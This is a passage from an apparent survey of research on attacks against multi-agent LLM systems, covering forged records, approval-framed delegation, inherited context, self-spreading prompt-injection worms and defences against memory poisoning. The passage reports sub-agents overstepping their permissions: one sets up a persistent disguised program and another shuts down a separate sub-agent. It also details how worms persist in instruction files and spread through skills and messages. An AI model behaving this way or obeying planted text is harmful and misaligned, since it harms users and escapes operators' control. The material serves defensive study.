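In Claude Code, the researchers could read the reports that sub-agents sent back. Opus 5 pointed out the missing catalogue information in all 180 trials when it opened the combined forgery itself, but Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned the problem in only 96.

The orchestrator made errors much more often when the sub-agent's report left out the warning, giving the attacker's answer in 54 of 84 trials without it and 21 of 96 with it. Even with the warning, the orchestrator did far worse than when it read the record itself, so the sub-agent's omission can't explain all the errors. On the annotation forgery, the difference was small enough to be chance (16 errors in 125 trials without the warning and 4 in 55 with it). The experiment also didn't control which reports contained a warning, and Haiku 4.5 may have left it out in cases that were harder anyway.

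Wang and Mannby suggest that when the orchestrator delegates, it no longer has an occasion to check. On the combined forgery, the orchestrator averaged 6.3 turns with tool calls when it worked alone and 3.2 when it delegated. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because delegation also changed what the orchestrator saw. A better test would have the orchestrator delegate in every run, and either require it to look at the original record once or prevent it from doing so.

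One experiment added a check to a real harness. Without a check, the system gave the attacker's answer in 15 of 40 trials. A verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3 of 40, and a verifier that was only told the store might be unreliable reduced it to 1 of 40. The difference between the two verifiers could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides no evidence that requiring a quotation works better than a warning. When the orchestrator was instructed to read the record itself, it made no errors in 40 trials.

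Telling an agent to distrust its files is attractive because it takes only one sentence in a prompt. But the agent may then also reject genuine corrections, which these error counts don't include.

### When the report is the only evidence

In a separate simulation, Wang and Mannby put three agents in a chain. The first tried to persuade the second, the worker, of a false answer. The worker then wrote a report for the third, the aggregator, which saw neither the attack nor the source. Five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, served as aggregators. When the attack had fooled the worker, the aggregator repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 trials. When the aggregators also saw the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the attack still fooled the workers.

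The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the aggregator had only one piece of evidence and no way to check it. Almost any model would have repeated the answer. The figure still shows that a strong model at the end of a chain can't make up for evidence it never receives. The second figure shows that these models could use the source when they had it.

Whether an agent accepts a message also depends on the channel it comes through. Models adopted a forged report in 102 of 120 trials (85 per cent) when it came as the result of a tool call to a sub-agent, and in 18 of 39 (46 per cent) when the identical text came as a message from a peer. With only 39 trials, the true rate for peer messages could plausibly be about 30 to 60 per cent, which is still well below the rate for tool results. Models seem to treat a sub-agent's output as a finding and a peer's message more as a claim,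 although the two deserve equal trust here because neither comes with its evidence.

### Is a system only as safe as its weakest agent?

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system's safety largely tracks that of its weakest agent. If $h_i$ is how often agent $i$ accepts a forgery when it works alone, and $h_{\text{system}}$ is the rate when the agents work together, the claim is roughly

$$h_{\text{system}} \approx \max_i h_i.$$

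On the annotation forgery, the system's error rate was fairly close to that of the weaker model alone. It was 11 per cent in Claude Code, compared with 12 per cent for the weaker model, and 24 per cent in Codex, compared with 32 per cent. On the combined forgery, however, Claude Code's error rate was 42 per cent, while Haiku 4.5's was 76 per cent. The system was far less safe than its orchestrator but considerably safer than its weakest agent.

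The errors of the weaker model, Haiku 4.5, did not predict which questions the delegated system would get wrong. On the annotation forgery, Haiku 4.5 alone got 22 questions wrong, and the delegated system failed on only 5 of those, along with 15 others. Some of this difference is noise, since repeated trials on the same fact disagreed 13 per cent of the time.

The claim also depends on the orchestrator being safe to begin with. Wang and Mannby report only two errors in 1,080 trials for orchestrators that read the files themselves, but that total covers only the forgeries that the orchestrators nearly always caught. Without any delegation, Codex accepted the correction notice in 172 of 180 trials despite its two flaws. Across all the forgeries with these flaws in the main results, orchestrators working alone gave the attacker's answer in 331 of 1,980 trials (about 17 per cent). A weaker sub-agent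 adds little risk if the orchestrator would accept the forgery anyway, so delegation does the most damage when the sub-agent misses a flaw that the orchestrator would have noticed.

Which agent is weakest also depends on the attack. In a simulated comparison of 18 models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave up a correct answer in every trial with a forged document, but never when a peer only asserted something false. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, gave up a correct answer in 8 per cent of trials with a forged document and 51 per cent of trials with a false assertion. Across the 18 models, those that resisted one kind of attack better tended to resist the other less well, so a developer can't rank models once and assume that the cheapest is always the weak point.

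Other results limit how far the finding applies. The attack failed in a code repository, perhaps because agents could check the claim with one text search. Agents also resisted explicit instructions wherever Wang and Mannby tested them. This second result is less reassuring, because Wang and Mannby didn't refine the instructions to get past each model, and MemGhost succeeded where simpler attacks on memory had failed.

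### Tasks that arrive already approved

*Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how an agent responds to a task that appears to have already been approved by another agent. One model, the planner, turned a request into steps, and a second, the executor, responded to them. The attacker wrote the request itself, and so had more control than a stranger who plants text in a web page. The 30 harmful requests included leaking data and sabotaging systems, and the researchers also wrote a version of each that looked like routine work.

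Liu and colleagues designed their experiment to separate three influences that earlier studies had often combined. In four conditions, they sent the executor the plain request, the reworded request, the planner's steps as an ordinary message, or the planner's steps with a system prompt stating that the planner had validated and approved the task. They measured the effect of approval as the difference between the last two conditions, using the reworded requests.

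A claimed approval raised compliance by 16 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 for GPT-4o mini, and lowered it by 17 for Claude Haiku 4.5. None of the study's 12 main comparisons remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. But when the same model served as both planner and executor, approval raised compliance by 18 to 23 points for the GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, and these results remained significant after the correction. A claimed approval therefore seems to raise compliance for some pairs of models, but this doesn't hold for delegation in general.

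Replacing the claim of approval with an instruction to evaluate the task independently reduced compliance from 60.0 to 13.3 per cent for the GPT model and from 60.0 to 23.3 per cent for DeepSeek. With a neutral prompt, which mentioned neither approval nor caution, compliance was 70.0 per cent for GPT and 46.7 per cent for DeepSeek. Removing the claim of approval therefore did not make GPT less compliant, but telling it to judge for itself did, much as with the suspicious verifier in Wang and Mannby's test.

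Rewording the request had a more consistent effect than approval. Over a larger set of 114 tasks, it raised compliance by 16 to 24 percentage points for three of the four executors and made no difference for Claude. It also reduced refusals by a planner running on Claude Haiku 4.5, from 47 per cent of the plain harmful requests to 9 per cent of the reworded ones.

The GPT executor complied only 6 per cent of the time after the planner refused, compared with 79 per cent when the planner produced steps. The requests that the planner accepted probably looked more innocent, so its steps may not have caused all of the difference. A careful agent can protect a careless one if it comes first and refuses. In Wang and Mannby's experiment, the careful agent came second and saw only what the careless one had passed on.

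These rates are rough. The executors were small models with no real tools, so "compliance" often meant writing out how to do the task. The model that judged the answers also gave compliance rates 13 to 28 percentage points higher than two other judges did.

### A trusted label

Orchestrators also decide which sub-agent to trust, and may base that decision on a label. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with a benchmark called TrustFork. Each task has four sub-agents, one of which has a goal that could harm the user. The orchestrator sees a label for each sub-agent, such as its model or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family, and the label may be false. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must choose a sub-agent to do the work. The results cover 27,826 valid runs on 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness, including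 systems led by GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

The orchestrator obtained a response from the risky sub-agent in 25.9 per cent of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6 per cent when they were reversed. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but in their worked examples the models behind the labels also change, so the labels may not account for all of it.

Honest sub-agents often failed to prevent the harm. When all four sub-agents responded and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0 per cent of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0 per cent. The dangerous recommendation often prevailed over the advice of three honest sub-agents, which supports Wang and Mannby's concern about weak agents.

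When one sub-agent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0 per cent of cases on average. Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs in which a risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, about 3 per cent of the total. A higher rate of acting on contradicted responses didn't always mean more harm. Under OpenCode, one of the three harnesses, Kimi K2.6 acted on the contradicted response every time but had one of the lowest scores for final harm. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48.6 per cent of cases and had a higher harm score. The two measures can differ because acting on bad advice doesn't always cause damage, and an orchestrator can also cause damage when no sub-agent contradicts the advice.

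The risk still spread in 13.4 per cent of tasks when the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, compared with 56.5 per cent when it did so afterwards. Orchestrators may simply correct the easy cases early, but an effect of timing is plausible because a later correction doesn't undo actions such as deleting a file.

### What a new sub-agent inherits

A harness can also give a new sub-agent too much context. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) found that OpenClaw can give a new sub-agent the parent's whole context, including its chat history, rather than just a brief. If the parent's context contains an attacker's text, every sub-agent created this way receives it, as do any sub-agents they create.

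In one experiment, researchers told the main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained a particular word. They then created a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When they sent the sub-agent a message containing the word, it read the file and reported the contents, although nobody had given it that rule directly. The rule was harmless, but one planted by an attacker would have passed to the sub-agent in the same way.

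Copying also makes an attack harder to undo. If agent $a$ creates sub-agent $b$ at time $t_0$, the sub-agent starts with

$$m(b) = m(a)\big|_{t_0},$$

where $m$ is the memory or context available to an agent. Removing the planted text from the parent at a later time $t_1$ doesn't change the sub-agent's copy. Cai and colleagues demonstrated a related problem with a shared file. The main agent recorded the file as verified and safe, while a sub-agent had changed the contents without the main agent knowing.

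In two further demonstrations, sub-agents used powers they didn't need. One ran a disguised program and set it to start again whenever the user logged in. Another, whose job was to report the price of Bitcoin, shut down a different sub-agent that was tracking the price. Cai and colleagues propose a registry that would fix each sub-agent's permissions when the sub-agent starts.

The experiments assume that the attacker has already compromised one agent, and the researchers typed the relevant commands themselves. The results show which actions OpenClaw permitted, but not how often a planted email would trigger them. The attacks also worked with models from five other companies, so changing the model is unlikely to prevent them.

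The design of the harness affected how planted text spread. Hermes and Agent Zero, another open-source agent, start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role instead of copying the parent's context. This stops planted text from spreading automatically, but the text can still reach the sub-agent if the parent includes it in the brief.

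## Experiments on content that spreads itself between agents

An agent that has both a memory and a way to send messages can store an attacker's text, reload it in a later session and send it to another agent, which may do the same. The text then spreads like a computer worm, without further action by the attacker. Radware's attack on ChatGPT, by contrast, needed the attacker's server to send each new email.

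Text spreads between agents in three steps. An agent writes the text to its memory, later recalls it into its context, and includes it (or a link to it) in something that another agent reads. The first two steps depend on the write rate and the recall rate, respectively, and the third is one way of using recalled text. A defence that reliably blocks any one of these steps stops the spread.

### Morris II

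Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, demonstrated an attack called Morris-II that spreads between email assistants. These assistants store incoming emails and search them for relevant material when they draft a message. If the search returns a hostile email, the model copies that email's instructions into the draft, along with private information from the victim's other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the new message and can then spread the instructions in the same way.

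*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test that used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, if each compromised assistant sent one message to each of ten others, it would compromise two on average, which is enough for an outbreak. The recipient doesn't have to click anything, but the attack works only if the application automatically stores, retrieves and acts on incoming email.

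### When an infection grows and when it dies out

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated much larger populations and derived an equation for the spread. The attack used an image altered too slightly for a person to notice, and the alterations made agents produce harmful output. Each agent kept an album of recent images. In every round, the agents paired off at random. One agent in each pair chose an image from its album and asked a question about it, and the other answered and added the image to its own album.

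Let $c$ be the share of agents that carry the hostile image and $t$ the time in rounds. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a carrier who asks the question passes the image to a partner who lacks it, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. In a large population, the share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{\beta c(1-c)}{2} - \gamma c.$$

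The first term counts new carriers. The questioner has the image with probability $c$, the partner lacks it with probability $1-c$, and there is only one pair for every two agents, hence the division by two. The second term counts losses. Taking out the common factor $c$ gives

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\left[\frac{\beta - 2\gamma}{2} - \frac{\beta c}{2}\right].$$

If $\beta \le 2\gamma$, the bracket is negative whenever any agent carries the image, so the infection dies out. If $\beta > 2\gamma$, a small infection grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off at $c = 1 - 2\gamma/\beta$, where the bracket is zero. This threshold arises because a carrier keeps the image for $1/\gamma$ rounds on average and, early on, passes it to $\beta/2$ agents per round. It therefore creates $\beta/(2\gamma)$ new carriers, and the infection grows only if that number is above one.

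Suppose $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Since $\beta$ is greater than $2\gamma = 0.2$, the infection grows. If one agent in a thousand carries the image at the start, the share of agents carrying it reaches about 2 per cent after 10 rounds, 26 per cent after 20 and 69 per cent after 30, and it levels off at 75 per cent.

If agents lose the image more quickly, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta$ still 0.8, the infection dies out because $\beta$ is less than $2\gamma$. Even if a tenth of all agents carry the image at the start, the share falls to about 3 per cent after 10 rounds and below 0.4 per cent after 30.

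Above the threshold, a larger population offers little protection. If every carrier always passes the image on and never loses it, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

In the largest simulation, the image infected nearly all of about a million agents within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues describe this as starting from a single agent, but to save computation they put the image into 1,024 albums. By their equation, starting from one agent would have added at least 14 rounds, though the image would still have spread.

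Shorter memories slowed the spread. In one set-up, 89 per cent of agents produced the harmful output in round 16 when each agent could store ten images, compared with 56 per cent when each could store two. But even with two images, the figure passed 90 per cent about seven rounds later. Agents that forgot quickly enough to stop the spread would also lose much of the benefit of having a memory.

The equation tracks which agents carry the image, but carriers don't always do harm. In some failed attacks, the image spread widely but few agents produced the exact output the attacker wanted. Carriers that don't produce that output can still infect other agents.

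### Text that must compete for a place in memory

Lee and Tiwari (*Prompt Infection*, 2024) studied hostile text that instructs each agent to repeat it to the next. They first tested it in applications where agents work in sequence, such as a document reader followed by a summariser and a writer. When each agent saw only part of the message history, text without the copying instruction rarely compromised more than two agents. Text with the instruction could spread further, but it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than when every agent saw the whole history.

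To steal data, the attack needed several agents to find information, pass it on and send it out. In longer sequences, it did slightly better without the extra work of copying itself. The attack was more successful overall against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o was better at recognising and ignoring the malicious text, but when it followed the text, it made fewer mistakes in copying it and carrying out the task.

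The second test was a simulated town in which agents on GPT-4o talked in random pairs. The researchers compromised one agent by overriding its instructions. The text reached every agent in a town of 10 after about 5 turns and in a town of 50 after about 11, so reaching five times as many agents took only a little over twice as long.

This spread depended on the memory system, which returned the three memories that scored highest on combined importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated importance from 1 to 10. It gave the hostile text an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns because other memories outranked it. The text spread through the whole town only when the researchers added wording that got the model to rate it 10. A memory system that scored stored text without having a model read it would have avoided this particular weakness.

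### Labelling messages from agents

Lee and Tiwari also proposed a defence called LLM Tagging, which puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the next agent can tell it apart from a user's request. On its own, the label reduced the attack's success rate by only 5 per cent. A model can still follow instructions labelled as coming from another agent, and in a system built on delegation it often should. The label also identifies only the last sender, so it doesn't show whether instructions have been laundered through other agents.

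Tagging worked much better when combined with other defences. Combining it with an instruction never to modify the user's request cut the attacks' success rate to 3 per cent, and combining it with "marking", which inserts a special symbol to separate agents' text from the user's, cut it to zero. Marking alone had also stopped every attack at first, but 76 per cent succeeded after the researchers changed the formatting of the hostile text. They report no attack designed to defeat tagging and marking together, so the result doesn't show that the combination would withstand one. They also acknowledge that automatically generated attacks might do better than their hand-written ones.

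### A worm in a deployed agent

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) tested a worm on OpenClaw, which has more than 40,000 active instances. The researchers, a different group from MemGhost's, ran several unmodified copies of OpenClaw on one isolated machine and connected them through a relay that imitated a group chat. They infected the first agent themselves and measured whether it infected a second.

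A trial counted as a success only if the second agent wrote the hostile text into its main instruction file, carried out the harmful task after a restart, and then passed the text on while answering an ordinary message. The infected agent had up to three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns. It sent the second agent a link to a web page, a recommendation for a "skill" (an add-on from a public marketplace), or the text itself in a direct message. Of the 2,250 trials, 63 per cent succeeded.

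| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Overall | Overall, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |

The average for first attempts is about 46 per cent, so repeated attempts account for much of the headline figure. The rate would be considerably lower if the agent gave up after one refusal or the owner noticed the first attempt. The high rates for skills may also overstate the attack's success, because the researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. None of the five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and several already have successors.

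The text remained in the instruction file after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested persistence. The researchers also followed 90 chains of infection for up to five hops between agents. Chains averaged 4.8 hops for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. Agents reword direct messages, so the instructions become vaguer and sound less authoritative at each hop, whereas links and skills lead every new victim to the same copy. These tests apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant model, so chains on other models would probably be shorter.

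To test whether the problem was specific to OpenClaw, Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on Hermes with the same model. They had to redesign it first, because Hermes scans skills before installing them and the scanner blocked the original versions every time. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when the agent requests it. The redesigned attack succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials, compared with 91 per cent for skills on OpenClaw. The weakness therefore affects both frameworks, but this worm could not have spread from one to the other unaided.

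Defences that target only the harmful task do not stop the worm from spreading. When the researchers prevented agents from running unapproved commands, none carried out the task, but the worm's text still reached the instruction file in 75 per cent of trials and agents passed it on in 70 per cent. These agents resemble the carriers in *Agent Smith* that infected others without producing harmful output. Warnings in the agent's own files helped somewhat. The most specific warning, against changing those files at an outsider's request, reduced the worm's overall success rate from 65 to 37 per cent on four of the models.

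OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm completely. It runs tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the instruction file when the session ends. Presumably it also discards changes the user wants, and the researchers did not measure how well agents did their ordinary work with the sandbox on. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files they found on GitHub had the sandbox enabled. Most were templates or backups, so they give only a rough idea of how many of the 40,000 instances use it.

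### Files that load themselves

The OpenClaw worm persists because the harness loads the instruction file at the start of every session. Once text is in such a file, the agent will read it in later sessions, whatever the user asks for.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) looked for files of this kind in the source code of three open-source frameworks, which it doesn't name because the developers were still working on fixes. It found 31 kinds of file or stored state that an agent could change and that later entered a model's context. The most useful to an attacker were lists of pending tasks that the harness checks on a schedule. After one hostile message, the next scheduled check could put the message's text back into the context and lead the agent to send it to other agents, with no person involved. Zha and Wang report three-hop chains within each framework and one three-hop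 chain that crossed between frameworks.

Their study also found that models followed hostile text more often when the harness loaded it as part of the user's prompt than when it was in the system prompt. If that is generally true, Anthropic's decision to move Claude Code's memories out of the system prompt may have helped less than intended. But the paper gives the two compliance levels only as "High" and "Lower". The files in the two positions also had different purposes, and a model is naturally more likely to act on a task list than on a description of the agent's identity. The paper reports 100 per cent compliance for both models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not the number of trials.

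Zha and Wang propose a defence called RTW-A, which aims to stop untrusted text from being stored, reloaded and then used to drive a risky action. It has four parts:

- The harness refuses to load a file that contains untrusted text into the context of an agent that can still take risky actions.
- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and policies. Only a trusted update from outside can.
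- New memories go into a holding area that the harness doesn't load. They move to trusted memory only if they fit a fixed format and come from an allowed source, which excludes free-form notes and instructions about future behaviour.
- An agent that has read outside material loses the ability to send messages to other agents, run commands or change trusted memory, unless someone approves the action or a separate check clears the material.

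The last rule follows the principle, cited by David C, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The first rule extends that principle to text that comes back in a later session.

In tests on one of the three frameworks, RTW-A blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated. They say it didn't disrupt legitimate work, but they give no figures for completed tasks, approvals or delays. The drawbacks could be substantial. An assistant replying to an email needs approval under the fourth rule, because it has read outside material and is trying to send a message. Agents can also no longer freely write useful notes in their own words. The defence works only if the harness controls every relevant read and action and keeps its labels across sessions. It doesn't stop an agent from giving its user a false summary, because summarising counts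 as low risk.

### From a test network to a real one

Zhang and colleagues used their success rates to project how the worm would spread through 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets $k = 5$ others per cycle and infects each with probability $a$, and that owners clean a share $\gamma$ of infected agents per cycle. In their model, a small infection grows if

$$(1 + ka)(1 - \gamma) > 1.$$

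With the average success rate of 63 per cent and 5 per cent of infected agents cleaned per cycle, the left side is 3.9, and the model predicts that nearly all agents become infected. If owners clean half of the infected agents per cycle, the left side is 2.1 and the infection still persists. The paper concludes that cleaning alone can't prevent an outbreak, but in the same model, cleaning 80 per cent lowers the left side to 0.83 and the infection dies out. Whether owners could clean that many depends on the length of a cycle, which the model doesn't specify. Cleaning 80 per cent of infected agents every day is conceivable, but doing it every few minutes would require automation.

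The five contacts per cycle are also an assumption, since none of these studies measured how often real agents exchange messages, or with whom. Many assistants probably deal with the same few partners, and contact between two infected agents causes no new infections. A large shared channel, on the other hand, could expose hundreds of agents to a single message, so an average of five can't represent both situations.

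Real networks also mix models. In *Agent Smith*, the image infected almost all of a population split evenly between two models, but the researchers had designed it to work on both. The projections for OpenClaw assume the same success rate for every agent. In a mixed network, an agent running a resistant model such as Kimi-K2.5 could keep the text from reaching other agents if it were their only link to the rest of the network, but it would make little difference if the text could reach them by another route.

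The experiments had no people in them either. Zhang and colleagues accept that someone in a group chat might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its instructions, and that ordinary conversation would make the hostile message less prominent. They expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs. No reported attack has yet spread this way outside research. In their model, each cleaned agent returns to the network as vulnerable as before, but an owner who has just removed a worm might well turn on the sandbox, which would stop the worm from reaching that agent again.

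Patching could work especially well against web pages and skills, the two routes that produced the longest chains. Every infection by either route leads back to one page or one package, so removing it would stop new infections by that route. Direct messages have no central copy to remove, but text sent this way degrades as agents pass it along.

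## Tests of defences against memory poisoning

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the worm in every trial, but a harness that prevented the agent from saving any notes would also have stopped it. A useful test therefore measures how many attacks still succeed, how often the defence blocks harmless material (its false alarms), and how well the agent does its ordinary work with the defence on. Most studies report only two of these three measures.

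A defence can act when text arrives, when the agent writes to memory, when the agent loads stored entries into its context, or just before the agent acts on them. Checks just before an action have the least supporting evidence.

### Screening incoming text

A detector checks an email or web page before the agent reads it, and blocks it or removes the suspicious part. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors built for prompt injection on the attacks in MPBench. PromptArmor, the strongest, uses a general-purpose language model to look for injections. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. In the table, the first figure is for the original detector and the second for the adapted one. Conspicuous attacks contain commands or repeated claims, while fact-like attacks read as ordinary information.

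| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Conspicuous attacks caught | Fact-like attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% → 47.67% | 0.33% → 5.33% | 51.67% → 48.33% | 18.34% → 46.66% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% → 61.00% | 45.00% → 8.67% | 68.33% → 72.78% | 28.34% → 43.33% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% → 61.60% | 1.00% → 2.67% | 84.44% → 74.45% | 42.50% → 42.34% |

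The original PromptArmor had the best balance, catching 67.67 per cent of attacks while flagging 1.00 per cent of harmless texts. But it caught twice as many of the conspicuous attacks as of the fact-like ones. Even a 1 per cent rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. If one incoming text in a thousand were hostile, then out of 100,000 texts PromptArmor would catch about 68 of the 100 hostile ones and flag 999 harmless ones, about 15 false alarms for every attack it caught.

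Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found an even wider gap. They wrote emails and calendar invitations for 16 attack scenarios, each in two versions, one that made demands and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85 per cent of the demanding versions and 6 per cent of the others. DataFilter caught none of either kind.

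An attack can also work without instructions, by storing false facts. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested such an attack with LongMemEval, a benchmark that asks questions about long chat histories. For each of 120 questions, a model invented a wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges that stated it, for instance that the user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. These 360 entries made up 1.2 per cent of the memory store and cut the agent's accuracy from 85 to 30 per cent. Aegis, the product under test, screens every write to memory in four stages, but it blocked none of the 360.

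Aegis does reasonably well on a standard set of hidden instructions. It caught 83.2 per cent of them, with false alarms on 3.5 per cent of harmless sentences that contain suspicious-looking words. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2 per cent with a false alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, but that rate belongs to a simpler version that caught 62 per cent, all through a filter for passwords and keys. The paper's unflattering result for Aegis is somewhat more credible because Karunanidhi's company makes it. The argument behind the result is also persuasive, because a filter that is given only the sentence about 15 playlists can't detect that the correct number is 20.

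Pulipaka and colleagues detected their own attack much more reliably with small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. The classifiers rated a randomly chosen poisoned document as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. If the poisoned documents all came from the same attack template, as in the main experiment, the classifiers may have learned to recognise that template. Only someone who runs the model can use this method, because it needs access to the activations.

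### A separate problem, or the same one

Dash and colleagues conclude that memory poisoning is "fundamentally different from prompt injection". They argue that a prompt injection usually contains a command that a detector can find in the text, whereas a good memory attack looks just like legitimate information. They call the detectors' weakness structural because adapting PromptArmor didn't help.

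Their other results make this less certain. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of fact-like attacks from 18 to 47 per cent, but also raised its false alarm rate from 0.33 to 5.33 per cent. CommandSans also improved on fact-like attacks and had far fewer false alarms. All three adapted detectors caught between 42 and 47 per cent of the fact-like attacks, which may be the most such detectors can achieve or only the limit of this training.

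The opposing view is that memory poisoning and ordinary prompt injection exploit the same flaw, the model's inability to separate instructions from data. Dash and colleagues list this flaw among the causes of memory poisoning and link it to the two kinds of attack that command the agent to remember something. These attacks are prompt injections with a delayed effect, so a model that reliably ignored commands in emails would ignore "remember this" as well as "send this".

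False facts fit the opposing view less well. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still treat a false statement about the office login page as data, and might use it as if it were true. But false facts can also do harm without memory, as when Wang and Mannby's agents accepted forged records within a single task. The detectors' results therefore mainly show a difference between commands and claims, and an attacker can use either with or without memory.

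The opposing view is stronger in a broader form, which holds that both attacks work because the model can't reliably tell where a piece of text came from, and that memory makes this worse by separating the text from its source. Dash and colleagues list this flaw too. An agent that knew that its "office policy" came from a stranger's email could doubt the policy even if it couldn't check it. The practical conclusion is to keep the detectors for commands and find other defences against false claims.

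### Telling the model what not to store

The easiest defence to add is an instruction in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that write their own memories. The first was a plain instruction not to form memories from injections in outside content. The second was an optimised instruction, which a program repeatedly rewrote in response to attacks that got past it. The third, called marking, put outside text between tags and added a strict reminder not to form memories from anything inside them. The fourth combined marking with the plain instruction.

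The researchers tested each defence against their original attack and an adaptive one. They made the adaptive attack by repeating their search for effective wording with access to the defended prompt. The table shows how often each attack put a false preference or belief into memory, with the original attack first.

| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Optimised instruction | Marking | Plain instruction and marking |
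|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0% for both | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
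| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

On Kimi K2.6, the optimised instruction cut the write rate from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent, but the adaptive attack raised it back to 64.6 per cent. Testing only the original attack would have made the problem look nearly solved. On DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same defence, the write rate rose from 0.4 per cent under the original attack to 25.2 per cent under the adaptive one. On Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it stayed at zero under both attacks. The pattern was similar for false memories about an agent's actions, but the rates were lower, with Kimi K2.6 rising from 2.5 to 37.5 per cent.

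No single defence works best on every model. Marking protected Kimi K2.6 against both attacks but did little for DeepSeek V4 Pro, where the optimised instruction worked much better. A developer who picked the best of the four defences for each model would keep the write rate below 4 per cent on every model except DeepSeek V4 Pro. However, that choice depends on already knowing the test results, and a model update could easily change which defence is best. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't combine the optimised instruction with marking, which would be an obvious next test.

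The zeros are encouraging, but they show only that neither of these attacks got through in 500 attempts. The search doesn't always find the strongest attack available, since in several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the original. A more determined attacker might still find an attack that works.

The defences seem to interfere little with ordinary use. With the plain and optimised instructions, all the models still saved memories at a high rate when users asked them directly. Requests to remember something from a document, such as the deadline in an email, are harder to handle because the defences instruct the assistant to distrust that kind of material. Since these defences are instructions to the assistant, they also don't help when a separate memory manager decides what to store.

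### Checking entries before they are stored

A harness can instead put a check between the agent's decision to write and the store. Torres and colleagues built one called AM-Sentry and tested it with five memory systems and four models. Without a defence, about 98 per cent of their planted texts reached the store, and about 60 per cent activated when the user later made an ordinary request.

AM-Sentry has three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a language model just judges whether a memory would be useful. At the middle level, the model gives four scores between 0 and 1: how identifiable and official the source is ($o$), how reliable the information is ($r$), how much the type of content could steer the agent ($t$), and how useful the memory would be ($u$). The harness then computes

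$$U = 0.6u + 0.4r, \qquad V = t(1-o),$$

and stores the memory only if the usefulness $U$ is above 0.4 and the vulnerability $V$ is below 0.6.

An instruction has $t = 1$ and an email from an untrusted sender has $o = 0.2$, so an instruction in such an email gets $V = 0.8$ and is rejected. The same instruction from a client, with $o = 0.5$, gets $V = 0.5$ and passes. Contact details have $t = 0.1$ and facts have $t = 0$, so the vulnerability test cannot reject them, whoever the sender is. Yet one of the paper's examples of an attack is an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. If the model rates that address as essential, $U$ is at least 0.6 and the false address is stored even with a reliability score of zero.

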